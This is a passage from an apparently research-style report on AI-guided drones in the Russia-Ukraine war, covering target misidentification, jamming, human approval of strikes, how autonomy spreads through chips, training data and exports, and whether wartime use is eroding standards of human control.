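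Misidentification is a more serious obstacle. Bad weather and cluttered surroundings can confuse the software, as can the inflatable tanks and fake guns that both armies put out. Targets may also be rare compared with everything else in view. Suppose software correctly marks 95% of enemy vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 5% of all others. If an area contains ten civilian or friendly vehicles for every enemy one, about a third of the vehicles it marks will be civilian or friendly. A person who approves each strike might catch many of these errors, but a drone working alone would attack some of the wrongly marked vehicles.

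Better recognition does not fully prevent strikes on the wrong target. ZIR's software can tell infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks apart, but soldiers near the front often drive civilian cars. Russia and Ukraine also use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and their infantry can look alike from above. Friendly fire is therefore a danger wherever the two sides' positions are close together or changing quickly. A commander can reduce the risk by restricting the search to an area with no friendly troops, but needs accurate reports of where those troops are.

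Sources also disagree about whether these systems can reliably hit moving targets. Makers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles travelling at 64 or 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press wrote in September 2025 that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. Both could be true, because a system that can follow a truck across an open field may lose it behind trees or smoke. The demonstration that NPR watched a year later involved a single car on a dirt road.

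Apart from ethics, commanders have practical reasons to distrust full autonomy. CSIS warns that AI models' behavior in combat is hard to predict and considers full autonomy risky unless operators can understand the software's decisions. A battalion commander who sends up an unreliable drone may lose soldiers because of it. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

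### Other answers to jamming

Fibre-optic drones are the main alternative to terminal guidance. A thin cable unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Russian forces began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment, so there is more human oversight than with terminal guidance. But the spool adds weight, and the cable limits the range and can snag or break.

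Militaries can also counter jamming without having a machine choose the target. One way is to make the radio link harder to jam. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its older drone did badly in Ukraine because it used fixed frequencies, and the company has since designed a newer model to resist jamming. Quantum Systems, a German firm, makes a reconnaissance drone that switches frequencies when one is blocked. Some weapons have no pilot's link and only need an accurate position fix. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes this to better satellite equipment.

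Ukraine's shortage of people also favours automation, and will continue to do so even if engineers overcome all jamming. Cables and better radios might have made autonomous attack unnecessary in many places if jamming were the only pressure, but a fibre-optic drone still needs a skilled pilot for each flight. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes extensive practice. The Ukrainian officers and officials whom Bondar interviewed want to take soldiers out of direct combat altogether, because Russia has far more soldiers.

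Competition is another reason. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan uses the war to illustrate a trap in which each side gains by escalating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Terminal guidance fits the first part of this description well, since a module that gets past Russian jammers helps Ukraine whether or not Russia has one. It is less certain that both sides would be better off holding back, because Ukraine has fewer soldiers and may believe that it would lose more than Russia if both gave up autonomous weapons.

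The achievements of AI drones are also easy to overstate. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's recent improvement partly to better use of drones but much more to combining drones, infantry and artillery.

### What the two governments say about approval

Officers and companies told CSIS that people made all of Ukraine's decisions to attack in 2025. Their long-term aim was to automate everything else. Ukraine had no legal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system", and its forces used "autonomous" loosely for almost any uncrewed machine. An official promise of human approval therefore did not specify whether a person had to approve each target or only the area and type of target.

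Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that no "killer robots" were in use yet. She described keeping a person in the loop as more like a safety measure, and said that a government white paper did not aim to limit military AI. On this account, Ukraine kept people in charge largely because the software was unreliable, so better software could weaken the case for keeping them there.

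Ukrainian leaders have said that machines may soon take over more of the decision to attack. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned in September 2025 that it was "only a matter of time" before drones attacked people with no human involved, according to UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*. A year later he warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, had predicted that people would be partly or fully out of decisions about striking targets by 2027, Euromaidan Press reports. These warnings and predictions don't amount to a policy of removing human approval, but they fit poorly with assurances that people will always decide.

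Manufacturers are similarly ambiguous. The head of testing at The Fourth Law told NPR that humans select the target, but in the same article the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the technology can also allow a drone "to choose a target autonomously". He told WhoWhatWhy that his company was already testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them. Other developers told the New York Times that some systems could already attack soldiers without human input, according to Newser. These statements are compatible if the more autonomous versions are still being tested or if crews leave those functions switched off.

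Russia has told UN meetings that people should keep control over autonomous weapons, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. This position could permit a drone like the Molniya, because Russia could argue that choosing the petrol station was enough control. Russian commanders could also have very different rules for the Lancet, the Geran and the V2U, but they have not published any.

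### How far outsiders can check

Each army examines the other's wrecked drones, so the best evidence about Russian drones comes from Ukraine and vice versa. The lack of a radio link in a wreck is good evidence that nobody could have approved the final choice of target, but finding a link is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because the link may have been jammed or the operator may have been watching ten other drones. Both governments also benefit from publicising the other side's autonomous weapons and keeping quiet about their own. Ukrainian officials refused to tell CSIS how long-range drones stay in contact with their operators during the final approach.

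Ukraine probably has better records than it has published. Its military streams video from many drones into a shared system called VEZHA, where analysts log what they see. Such recordings could show when a pilot marked a target, how long the pilot had looked at it and whether the drone hit the same object. They would be least useful for the attacks most relevant to this question, in which the drone loses its link and its video stops.

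## How does autonomy spread without a weapons sale?

A processor, a set of labelled images or an experienced engineer can cross a border without appearing in any record of arms transfers. Both Russia and Ukraine have improved their drones with this kind of help, and since 2025 Ukraine has also supplied others with data, training and finished weapons. Most of what is known to have spread this way is better navigation, terminal guidance or piloting skill. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has passed on a working ability to select targets.

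### Processors and cameras

A drone that interprets its own camera images needs a small but powerful computer on board. The American company Nvidia sells one called Jetson, which is common in civilian robots. Faragasso studied published images of captured Lancet drones for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, he reported that one contained a Jetson TX2. Lancets also carried a Swiss navigation module and a Czech motor popular with model-aircraft hobbyists. The battery was the only part he could identify as Russian, though the Lancet's maker says it produces the airframe and camera itself.

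Faragasso writes in his key findings that the Jetson lets the Lancet seek and track objects autonomously, but in his main text he writes that it helps the drone identify possible targets and pass them to an operator. NACP (2024), the Ukrainian anti-corruption agency that keeps a database of foreign parts in Russian weapons, wrote that the Lancet attacks after its operator gives a command. The same processor could do either job, so finding one in a wreck shows what the weapon might be able to do but doesn't show how much its crew let it do on its own.

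The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence says can choose its own targets, raises the same problem. It has a newer Jetson Orin on a Chinese-made computer board, which DroneXL (2025) says lets it identify targets without constant human input. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* says the V2U probably also navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. The drone also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a pilot could fly it by video. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported a Jetson in a new Russian missile and a Chinese-made camera in the jet-powered Geran-4, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

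China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, but this share is a poor guide to where the drones' autonomous functions came from. Kempkey and colleagues take the figure from a 2025 commentary and do not explain which parts count as critical. Many electronic parts have nothing to do with targets. For example, the Chinese company Harxon makes satellite-navigation antennas, which help a drone find its way. It admitted working with the Alabuga drone factory to reporters who were posing as a Russian military contractor for Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026). In the V2U, most of the parts came from China, but the processor that would do any target recognition was an American design.

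### Guidance software and add-on modules

Some software comes with the chip. Faragasso notes that the Lancet's module runs Nvidia software, which Russian designers can build on. To turn general image-processing software into part of a weapon, someone still has to add the target profiles and the rules for what the drone does when it finds a match.

Companies sell much of this second layer as guidance modules that fit many airframes, and foreign firms and investors have joined the business in Ukraine. The Bumblebee, which steered itself into a building that a soldier had marked, came from a venture backed by the former head of Google. In 2026 Helsing, a German company known for military AI software, agreed to produce drones with the Ukrainian firm Culver Aerospace, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. A partnership like this can put one country's software into another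 country's airframe, and a database of arms transfers would record at most the airframe.

The law firm CMS says that Ukraine's export rules of July 2026 cover software and technologies as well as finished drones, and that the minimum contract value for drones does not apply to components. Even a small order of guidance modules may therefore need a permit.

The modules in wide use at the front mostly provide terminal guidance, so a person still marks the target. But these modules could spread target selection to new users more easily than any other channel, because a maker that develops this function can add it to a product that already fits the customer's drones.

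### Training data

Recognition software learns from labelled pictures, and Ukraine has a large supply of them. In January 2026 it opened the Dataroom, a secure platform built with the American software company Palantir, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). On 12 March the government extended access to foreign partners. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights and said the aim was to make drones and other weapons more autonomous.

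Partners can train models on the pictures but cannot take them away. In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) see this as a way to preserve Ukraine's bargaining power, which would shrink if it handed over the videos permanently. Partners also have to return for new material. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* notes that Russian crews fit cages and improvised armour to their tanks, so a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise the tanks.

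The restriction covers the pictures but not what a model has learned from them. A company presumably keeps its trained model, since it would otherwise gain little. It can then install the model, which is in effect a set of target profiles, in its own products.

Britain was the first foreign government to get access to Avengers AI Labs, Ukraine's main AI training platform, under a deal signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the platform holds more than 5 million frames, most of them from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for technology that keeps working without communications or satellite navigation.

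Systems trained on this data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to an earlier statement by the Ukrainian ministry cited in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). The figure refers to recognition, and the ministry did not claim that machines decided to attack these targets. In DELTA, the software picks out objects in video for people to assess.

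Britain's first projects are even further from target selection. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes one project that turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor to protect military bases, and another on low-power chips for future drones. But Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, cites a defence source who said Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

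The two governments also published a legally non-binding *Joint Declaration of Intent*. It calls for "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive" military AI but does not mention human approval of attacks. It also lets the partners share the results with trusted allies by mutual agreement, so a model trained on Ukrainian footage could end up in the weapons of a country that has no agreement with Ukraine.

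### Instructors, volunteers and engineers

People carry knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to fly through jamming or when to change frequency. CEPA reports that Ukraine sent more than 200 service personnel to the Middle East to help defend allied states against Iranian air attacks. They could teach a great deal about shooting down Shaheds, but that knowledge has little to do with how a weapon chooses people or vehicles to attack.

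Foreigners also train in Ukraine. A photograph in Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) shows foreign volunteers who hoped to become drone pilots at basic training with a Ukrainian brigade that February. Kempkey and colleagues cite a July 2025 report that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American drug cartels had joined the country's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already been rising for years, so the alleged trainees cannot explain the start of the increase. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has spread so far.

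Terminal guidance may make piloting skill less valuable, because beginners need less practice when they use it. Engineers who can retrain the software or fit it to a new airframe would then matter more than pilots. They are also harder to track, because an engineer who changes employers or visits a partner's factory does not look like a military adviser.

### Exchange among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

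Kempkey and colleagues describe these four countries as a learning community that trades battlefield lessons, develops weapons together and coordinates procurement and sanctions evasion. The evidence for this cooperation is uneven. Iran's sale of the Shahed and its production methods to Russia is well documented, but little is known about what North Korean workers do at the Russian factory.

China's role is harder to interpret because much of it is trade by companies. Nordsint reports that exporters labelled Harxon's antennas as agricultural components to get around China's ban on selling dual-use goods to military users. The Chinese government may be tolerating this trade or failing to stop it. Either would help Russia a great deal, but that is different from a government sharing its autonomous-weapons technology.

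Kempkey and colleagues also write that lessons from Shaheds in Ukraine shape the weapons that Iran later gives to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Their source for the testing and feedback dates from November 2022, about three months after the first Shaheds reached Russia, so it could have covered little of this cycle. In 2025, Ukraine reported an Iranian-made Shahed with an Nvidia computer, which is better evidence of feedback, though the computer may only have helped the drone navigate. None of these cases involves one of the four countries giving target-selection software to another.

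| Channel | Documented case | What it carried | How close it came to target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and cameras | Jetson modules in the Lancet and V2U | Onboard image processing | Made it possible; actual use disputed or unclear |
| Software and modules | The Bumblebee in Ukraine | Terminal guidance | A person marked the target |
| Training data | British access to Avengers AI Labs | Material for teaching software to recognise military objects | Close, but early projects have other purposes |
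| People | Ukrainian teams in the Middle East; foreign volunteers in Ukraine | Air-defence and piloting skill | Little connection |
| Exchange among the four states | Shahed production in Russia | Designs, parts and labour | Possible in one camera-equipped Shahed |

A weapon that selects targets needs several of these things at once. The Molniya drone that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia carried an imported Nvidia computer, but Russian engineers presumably wrote or adapted the software that recognised propane tanks. If so, the best-documented case of machine target selection in this war depended on both a foreign part and skills that Russia already had. Armed groups could buy the same computer, but many would struggle to write or adapt the software.

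### Ukraine starts to export

Foreign companies came to Ukraine to test their own products before they could buy Ukrainian ones. In 2025 Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, launched "Test in Ukraine", a programme in which foreign developers try out drones, robots, AI and jammers in near-combat conditions. CEPA writes that the developers get direct feedback from front-line users. If Russian jamming defeats a firm's software, the firm can rewrite it and sell the improved version to other customers.

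Finished Ukrainian drones took longer to leave the country, because for most of the war the law required manufacturers to send everything to the front. President Zelenskyy announced in September 2025 that Ukraine would open exports (Matviienko, 2026, *The Red Tape of Ukraine's Semi-Open Arms Exports*). The commission that approves exports met in February 2026 for the first time in eight months (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian enterprises receive first permits to export weapons*). It approved most of the 40 applications (Kohanets, 2026, *Ukraine Could Export Billions in Military Goods in 2026*).

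Ukraine also approved production of the Linza 3.0 drone by a joint venture in Germany. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Identifies 1st Military Exporter, Approves Linza 3.0 Drone for Production* calls it the first Ukrainian drone to be made abroad through a formal technology transfer.

Demand for Ukrainian drones grew quickly once the war with Iran began. In April, Gulf states wanted them to stop Shaheds, but Matviienko found that Ukraine was not yet selling them. C4ISRNet's *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (2026) describes a Ukrainian producer who spent months turning down orders he could not legally fill. *Exports under special supervision* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, attributes the delay to slow licensing. It also finds that Kyiv saw exports as a political tool and favoured buyers that supported it against Russia.

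On 1 July 2026 Ukraine's government adopted Resolution No. 875, a faster procedure that removed most applications from the commission's review, according to Chambers' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies*. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the main terms in *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*. Countries with a "Drone Deal", a long-term cooperation agreement, can get permits within 30 days for contracts worth at least 15 million hryvnia (about $340,000). The buyer's government must give guarantees. The buyer may use the technology but does not acquire the intellectual property. Resale requires Ukraine's written consent, and Ukraine receives 20% of the value when a product made with its technology goes to a third country.

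Official lists of partners differ. The ministry said the Netherlands, Lithuania and Latvia had concluded such deals by the end of June, while *Drone Deal*, from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, lists ten-year agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The ministry may have been counting a different kind of agreement.

Ukraine's first export of finished combat drones went to the United States. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine clears its first-ever export of finished combat drones* reports that F-Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, received a permit on 1 July for a batch of its F10 FPV strike quadcopters. But C4ISRNet reported in May that the US government had bought 1,000 Ukrainian P1SUN drones in April. Both reports could be right if the P1SUNs were still awaiting delivery in July or did not count as combat drones. The F10 had placed sixth among 25 suppliers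 in an American competition and won a prototype order for 2,000. F-Drones also plans an $18.4 million factory in Ohio.

Zelenskyy has proposed a far larger deal, worth $50 billion over five years, to produce up to 10 million drones annually, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Drone deals*. At full volume, that would be about $1,000 per drone. Before going further, the United States wanted to run its own tests and get access to Ukrainian intellectual property, which the July terms withhold from buyers. The two governments then signed a statement of intent that allows exports for testing and perhaps joint production later, as Raufoglu reports in *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*.

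Zelenskyy called the risk of Ukrainian weapons and technology reaching Russia "a serious challenge", according to Euronews (2026). The published terms reflect this concern by excluding companies with Russian owners and controlling resale, but they do not require a buyer to keep a person in charge of each attack. Euromaidan Press does not describe the F10 as choosing its own targets, so the available evidence suggests that this sale spread a drone but not autonomous targeting.

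### Changes after delivery

One of the July terms requires a buyer that modernises a weapon after the sale to send Ukraine the technical documentation. Ukraine could then learn of a change in how a drone chooses targets, though the ministry's summary does not specify whether a software update counts as modernisation. The summary also mentions no requirement for Ukraine to approve the change or for anyone to publish the documents.

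A software update can greatly change human oversight of a drone after it is sold. Suppose an army buys a drone with a camera, a capable processor and terminal guidance. It attacks only targets that a pilot has marked, and it flies the last 500 m by itself. One update could extend that distance to 3 km. Another could make the drone search for vehicles and suggest targets, and a third could remove the step in which the pilot confirms the attack. The sales contract would still list the same model, and the drone would look the same. An update could also increase oversight, for instance by adding a confirmation step or limiting the area the drone may search.

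A drone's hardware limits what a software update can add. The original Shahed-136 had no camera, so Russia had to add hardware before software could make it recognise a fuel tank. But a drone sold with a camera and a Jetson computer for navigation already has most of what it would need for target recognition. As more makers fit such parts to cope with jamming, outsiders will find it harder to tell from the hardware whether a drone only navigates or also selects targets.

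It also matters who can change the software. A manufacturer that issues regular updates, as Turkish firms do for their drones, could alter the approval step for many customers at once. A buyer with access to the source code could make this change itself without telling anyone. Recognition software needs frequent updates, and a routine update could easily include a change to the approval step.

Arms-transfer records could show this spread only if they listed each weapon's software version and available modes, and if someone kept them current. Without such records, investigators depend on recovering a drone with its memory intact. If the Russians had encrypted the data on the Molniya drones, investigators in Zaporizhzhia would have had little evidence beyond a missing antenna.

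## Does use in war change what counts as human control?

Use in war probably does change what counts as human control, though the evidence is better for air defence systems than for drones. In international relations, a "norm" is a shared idea of what behaviour is appropriate, and scholars mostly look for norms in treaties, speeches and campaigns. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argued that norms also arise from what armed forces repeatedly do when they design, test and use weapons. If they are right, the spread of drones could lower the accepted standard of human oversight even if no government argued for lowering it.

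### From a design choice to a lower standard

Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well, such as hitting a target quickly. A procedural norm can gradually change the content of a fundamental one. Suppose every government agrees that people must control the use of force. If crews routinely exercise that control by pressing a button within seconds, "control" may come to mean pressing the button, even though the agreed wording stays the same.

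The process starts with engineers deciding which tasks to give the machine. In the 1970s navies worried about low-flying anti-ship missiles that left crews too little time to react, so designers automated detection, tracking and firing. Bode said in an interview for the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that such choices often determine how much control people have, and that there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use. Armed forces then train with the weapon and use it routinely, until officers and officials no longer find the smaller human role unusual. The designers of the next system take that role as their starting point and automate a little more. Bode (2025) stresses in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that nobody intended the result, which built up over decades of small decisions.

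Public debate could interrupt this process if governments examined what their forces already do. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, found that participants in UN talks on autonomous weapons mostly ignored the standard that existing weapons had set, distanced themselves from it or spoke of it approvingly, without scrutinising it.

### What air defence crews could understand

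In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, from guns that protect a single ship to ballistic missile interceptors. They relied on manufacturers' publicity, defence ministries' factsheets, think-tank reports, the trade press and older databases. They warn that many capabilities are secret, that makers use "autonomous" inconsistently and that outsiders rarely know the rules of engagement.

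In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems, including the French Crotale and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. To stop an attack, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it and react within that time. The longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

The best evidence on what operators understood comes from accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and about a week later Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign. The software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The officer who decided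 to fire was 22 and had just finished training. Bode and Watts report that the US Army trusted the automatic mode so much that it cut crews' training and experience. Engineers already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and that the equipment for recognising friendly ones was unreliable, but the crew didn't know enough to overrule the software.

Bode and Watts write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto an attack, but the British inquiry found that this crew had about a minute. That is about ten times the six seconds available with the short-range systems, yet the crew still made the wrong decision. More time would therefore have helped little unless the crew also had a reason to doubt what was on the screen. This supports the three conditions Bode and Watts set for meaningful human control: operators must understand how the system picks targets, understand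 the situation around them and be able to question the system's output.

Accidents show how human control can fail but not how often it does. Bode and Watts studied the two Patriot incidents and the shooting down of three airliners, all of which led to investigations because people had died. Investigators rarely examine cases where an operator spots an error and holds fire.

An American law is the clearest sign that routine use can weaken a rule even when the rule itself stays the same. Since 1987 it has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal force "except by affirmative human decision", a phrase Congress never defined. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, judged that the law had made little difference and that a "warm body" at the control station was enough to satisfy it. This is, however, one expert's judgement about one army.

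The standard for human control can also rise again, as it did after the Patriot accidents. New rules required crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before engaging a target. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a check. The United States accepted that limit after Patriot had killed American and British aircrew. An army may be less willing to accept one when the people it wrongly kills are civilians on the other side.

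### Does the precedent extend to loitering munitions?

Bode and Watts applied the same approach to loitering munitions in their 2023 study. Of the 24 models they catalogued, makers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The longest-ranged of the anti-personnel and anti-armour models can strike anywhere within 50 km of the launch point, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. A commander can set a much smaller search area, but some makers are adapting their munitions for launch from aircraft, which extends their reach.

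| | Air defence systems | Loitering munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Models studied | 28 | 24 |
| States with at least one of them | At least 60 | At least 16 |
| Typical targets | Missiles and aircraft | Radars, vehicles and, for 14 models, people |
| Time | About six seconds from detection to engagement in several short-range systems | 15 minutes to six hours in the air for anti-personnel and anti-armour models |
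| Area | Around a fixed site, a unit or a ship | Up to 50 km from the launch point for those models |

Both columns use figures from Bode and Watts, but the times measure different things. An air defence operator may have too little time to think, while the operator of a loitering munition may have plenty of time but face a scene that has changed since launch.

The 2023 study is weaker evidence than the air defence study that the standard of human control has fallen. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they cannot tell whether crews use the autonomous modes that some munitions appear to have. They also describe human approval of strikes as an accepted principle that states should affirm and strengthen. This fits their wider argument only if the formal principle has survived but the quality of approval has declined, and the catalogue contains little direct evidence about quality.

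Parts of the catalogue are now out of date. In 2023 Bode and Watts found references to AI in only two of the 24 munitions, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. Since then both armies in Ukraine have adopted software that completes an attack after the link to the operator fails. In her 2025 restatement, Bode extends the argument to AI systems that help staff analyse data and suggest targets. Here too a person makes the final decision, but may trust the output too readily or have little time to check it. For weapons, she still relies mainly on the two earlier catalogues. She also writes that the UN panel on Libya described a Kargu-2 attack without human supervision, but the panel did not go that far.

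It is hard to show that air defence set the precedent for loitering munitions. The planners of AXILLARY, the American radar-hunting drone, left out the operator in 1973 to save money. That was before two of the short-range air defence systems in the study entered service, the Crotale in 1978 and the American Phalanx gun in 1980. In Ukraine, jamming and a shortage of pilots explain most of the recent automation. Designers facing similar pressures could make similar choices without any shared norm. A legal review that approved a new munition because air defence crews already had only seconds to decide would be much stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have published one.

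### A new norm or a broken rule?

Armed forces can break a rule without changing it, so repeated behaviour alone cannot prove that a norm has changed. How a force explains its behaviour helps show whether it has. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule if it breaks it but defends itself by claiming an exception. Concealing or denying the behaviour also suggests that the rule still stands. If a government openly defends the behaviour as proper and others begin to do the same, the norm has probably changed.

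STM, the Kargu's maker, denied that the weapon had attacked without an operator in Libya, which suggests that such attacks had not become acceptable. Five years later it boasted of full autonomy at an exercise. Attitudes may have changed in between, but the difference in audience may explain just as much, since STM was first answering an accusation about a real war and later trying to impress potential customers.

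Bode, in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, treats the design and use of drones as one way states contest the law on using force. This captures something that legal analysis can miss, but it makes a challenge to a rule harder to tell apart from a breach. Bode and Huelss claim only that drone strikes created a status quo that is now harder to challenge, not that such practices create customary international law, which requires widespread state practice and a belief that the law allows or demands it. Their claim is plausible, but almost any continued use of a weapon would fit it.

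Silence from other governments is also ambiguous. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react can be evidence of acceptance, provided that states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. The case of the Phalanx meets these conditions fairly well, since governments have known about the weapon for decades and many have bought it. Silence about how crews approve strikes with loitering munitions is much weaker evidence, because armies keep those procedures secret.

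Some of those who accepted automated air defence also gave reasons that do not apply to loitering munitions. Norway said in 2017 that highly automatic weapons already in use were not "fully autonomous" because they worked within tight limits of space and time, according to *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to keep meaningful human control. Its reasons, which Bode and Watts quote, were that the systems operate in fairly controlled settings, target munitions instead of people and allow a human override. A munition that searches a town for soldiers does not meet at least the first two of these conditions. Someone could therefore consistently accept the Phalanx and reject such a munition, which weakens the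 idea that accepting one makes it easier to accept the other.

Condemnation can preserve a norm that some states are breaking, because other states see that they will face consequences for doing the same. Condemnation is less effective when the accusers break the norm too. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the security scholar Herbert Lin's example of submarine warfare in the Second World War, when navies sank merchant ships in breach of agreed rules. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated those rules but did not base his sentence on the violations, partly because the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific. Russia and Ukraine could create a similar problem if both come to rely on drones that select their own targets.

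### When less operator input might help

Supporters of autonomy dispute the assumption behind all of this, that less input from the operator means a lower standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues, in Bode and Huelss's summary, that autonomous weapons could fight more humanely because fear, hatred and revenge would not influence them. Others point to homing weapons, which can hit their targets more precisely than unguided ones. Under the reading of the law that Hitoshi Nasu applied to the Kargu-2, an autonomous attack can be lawful even if no person makes a judgement at the moment of the strike.

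One of the accidents in the air defence study supports this view. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's systems. They trusted those systems too little, the opposite of the Patriot crew's mistake. Terminal guidance is a more everyday example. It keeps a drone that has lost its link on course for the vehicle its pilot marked, and so carries out the pilot's choice more faithfully.

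This case is weaker when the machine also chooses the target. Critics cited by Bode and Huelss doubt that software can tell fighters from civilians, and a machine's lack of anger does not help it do so. Cheaper and safer strikes may also lead governments to use force more often, so a weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack could still kill more civilians in total.

The disagreement is partly about what human control is for. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* points out that if the aim is legal responsibility, a rule making the owner liable for every malfunction might be enough. If the aim is to protect the dignity of the person killed, most accounts require a human to be the final link in the attack. Removing the last human approval could therefore meet the first standard but breach the second. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", as *Capturing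 the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* notes, and the word "appropriate" leaves the aim open. Bode's first recommendation is that governments should specify what they expect the human to achieve, such as correcting errors, slowing decisions down or ensuring accountability. Without that, nobody can judge whether an operator with six seconds is performing poorly or has no meaningful role.

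### What the public accepts

Public acceptance matters as well as acceptance by armed forces. Bode and Huelss cite a 2013 poll in which 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes, and argue that the promise of precise attacks without risk to American troops helped make drones seem appropriate. But remote crews carried out those strikes, so the poll is weak evidence that the public would accept machines that choose targets.

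The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people across nine countries for the study: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland, the United States, China and Taiwan. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose hypotheses to fit the results. They asked about six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the AI supported human decisions, acted with a human in the loop or acted autonomously.

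Support for military AI was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. Still, Jungherr and colleagues found no general opposition to military AI and call public opinion "conditionally permissive". The strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish foreign policy views. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force, but not clearly less supportive of military AI as a whole. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its military use more. The researchers suggest that some of them may consider military AI a strategic necessity.

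These results fit one part of Bode's account. If the public objects mainly to removing the human altogether, armies can reduce what the human does with much less resistance. But the survey cannot show that this has happened, because "human in the loop" could describe both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who has six seconds. It also measured opinion in only one month, shortly before the war with Iran, so it cannot show whether wars have changed people's minds. It did not cover Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey or Iran, where governments and manufacturers have done much to establish these practices.

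## Have export controls held back the spread?

Export controls have delayed some drone sales, made others more expensive and sent many buyers to other suppliers. They have seldom kept a determined government from getting armed drones. They also do little to limit autonomy. Governments designed the strictest controls to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, so those rules classify drones by range and payload.

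### What the three agreements cover

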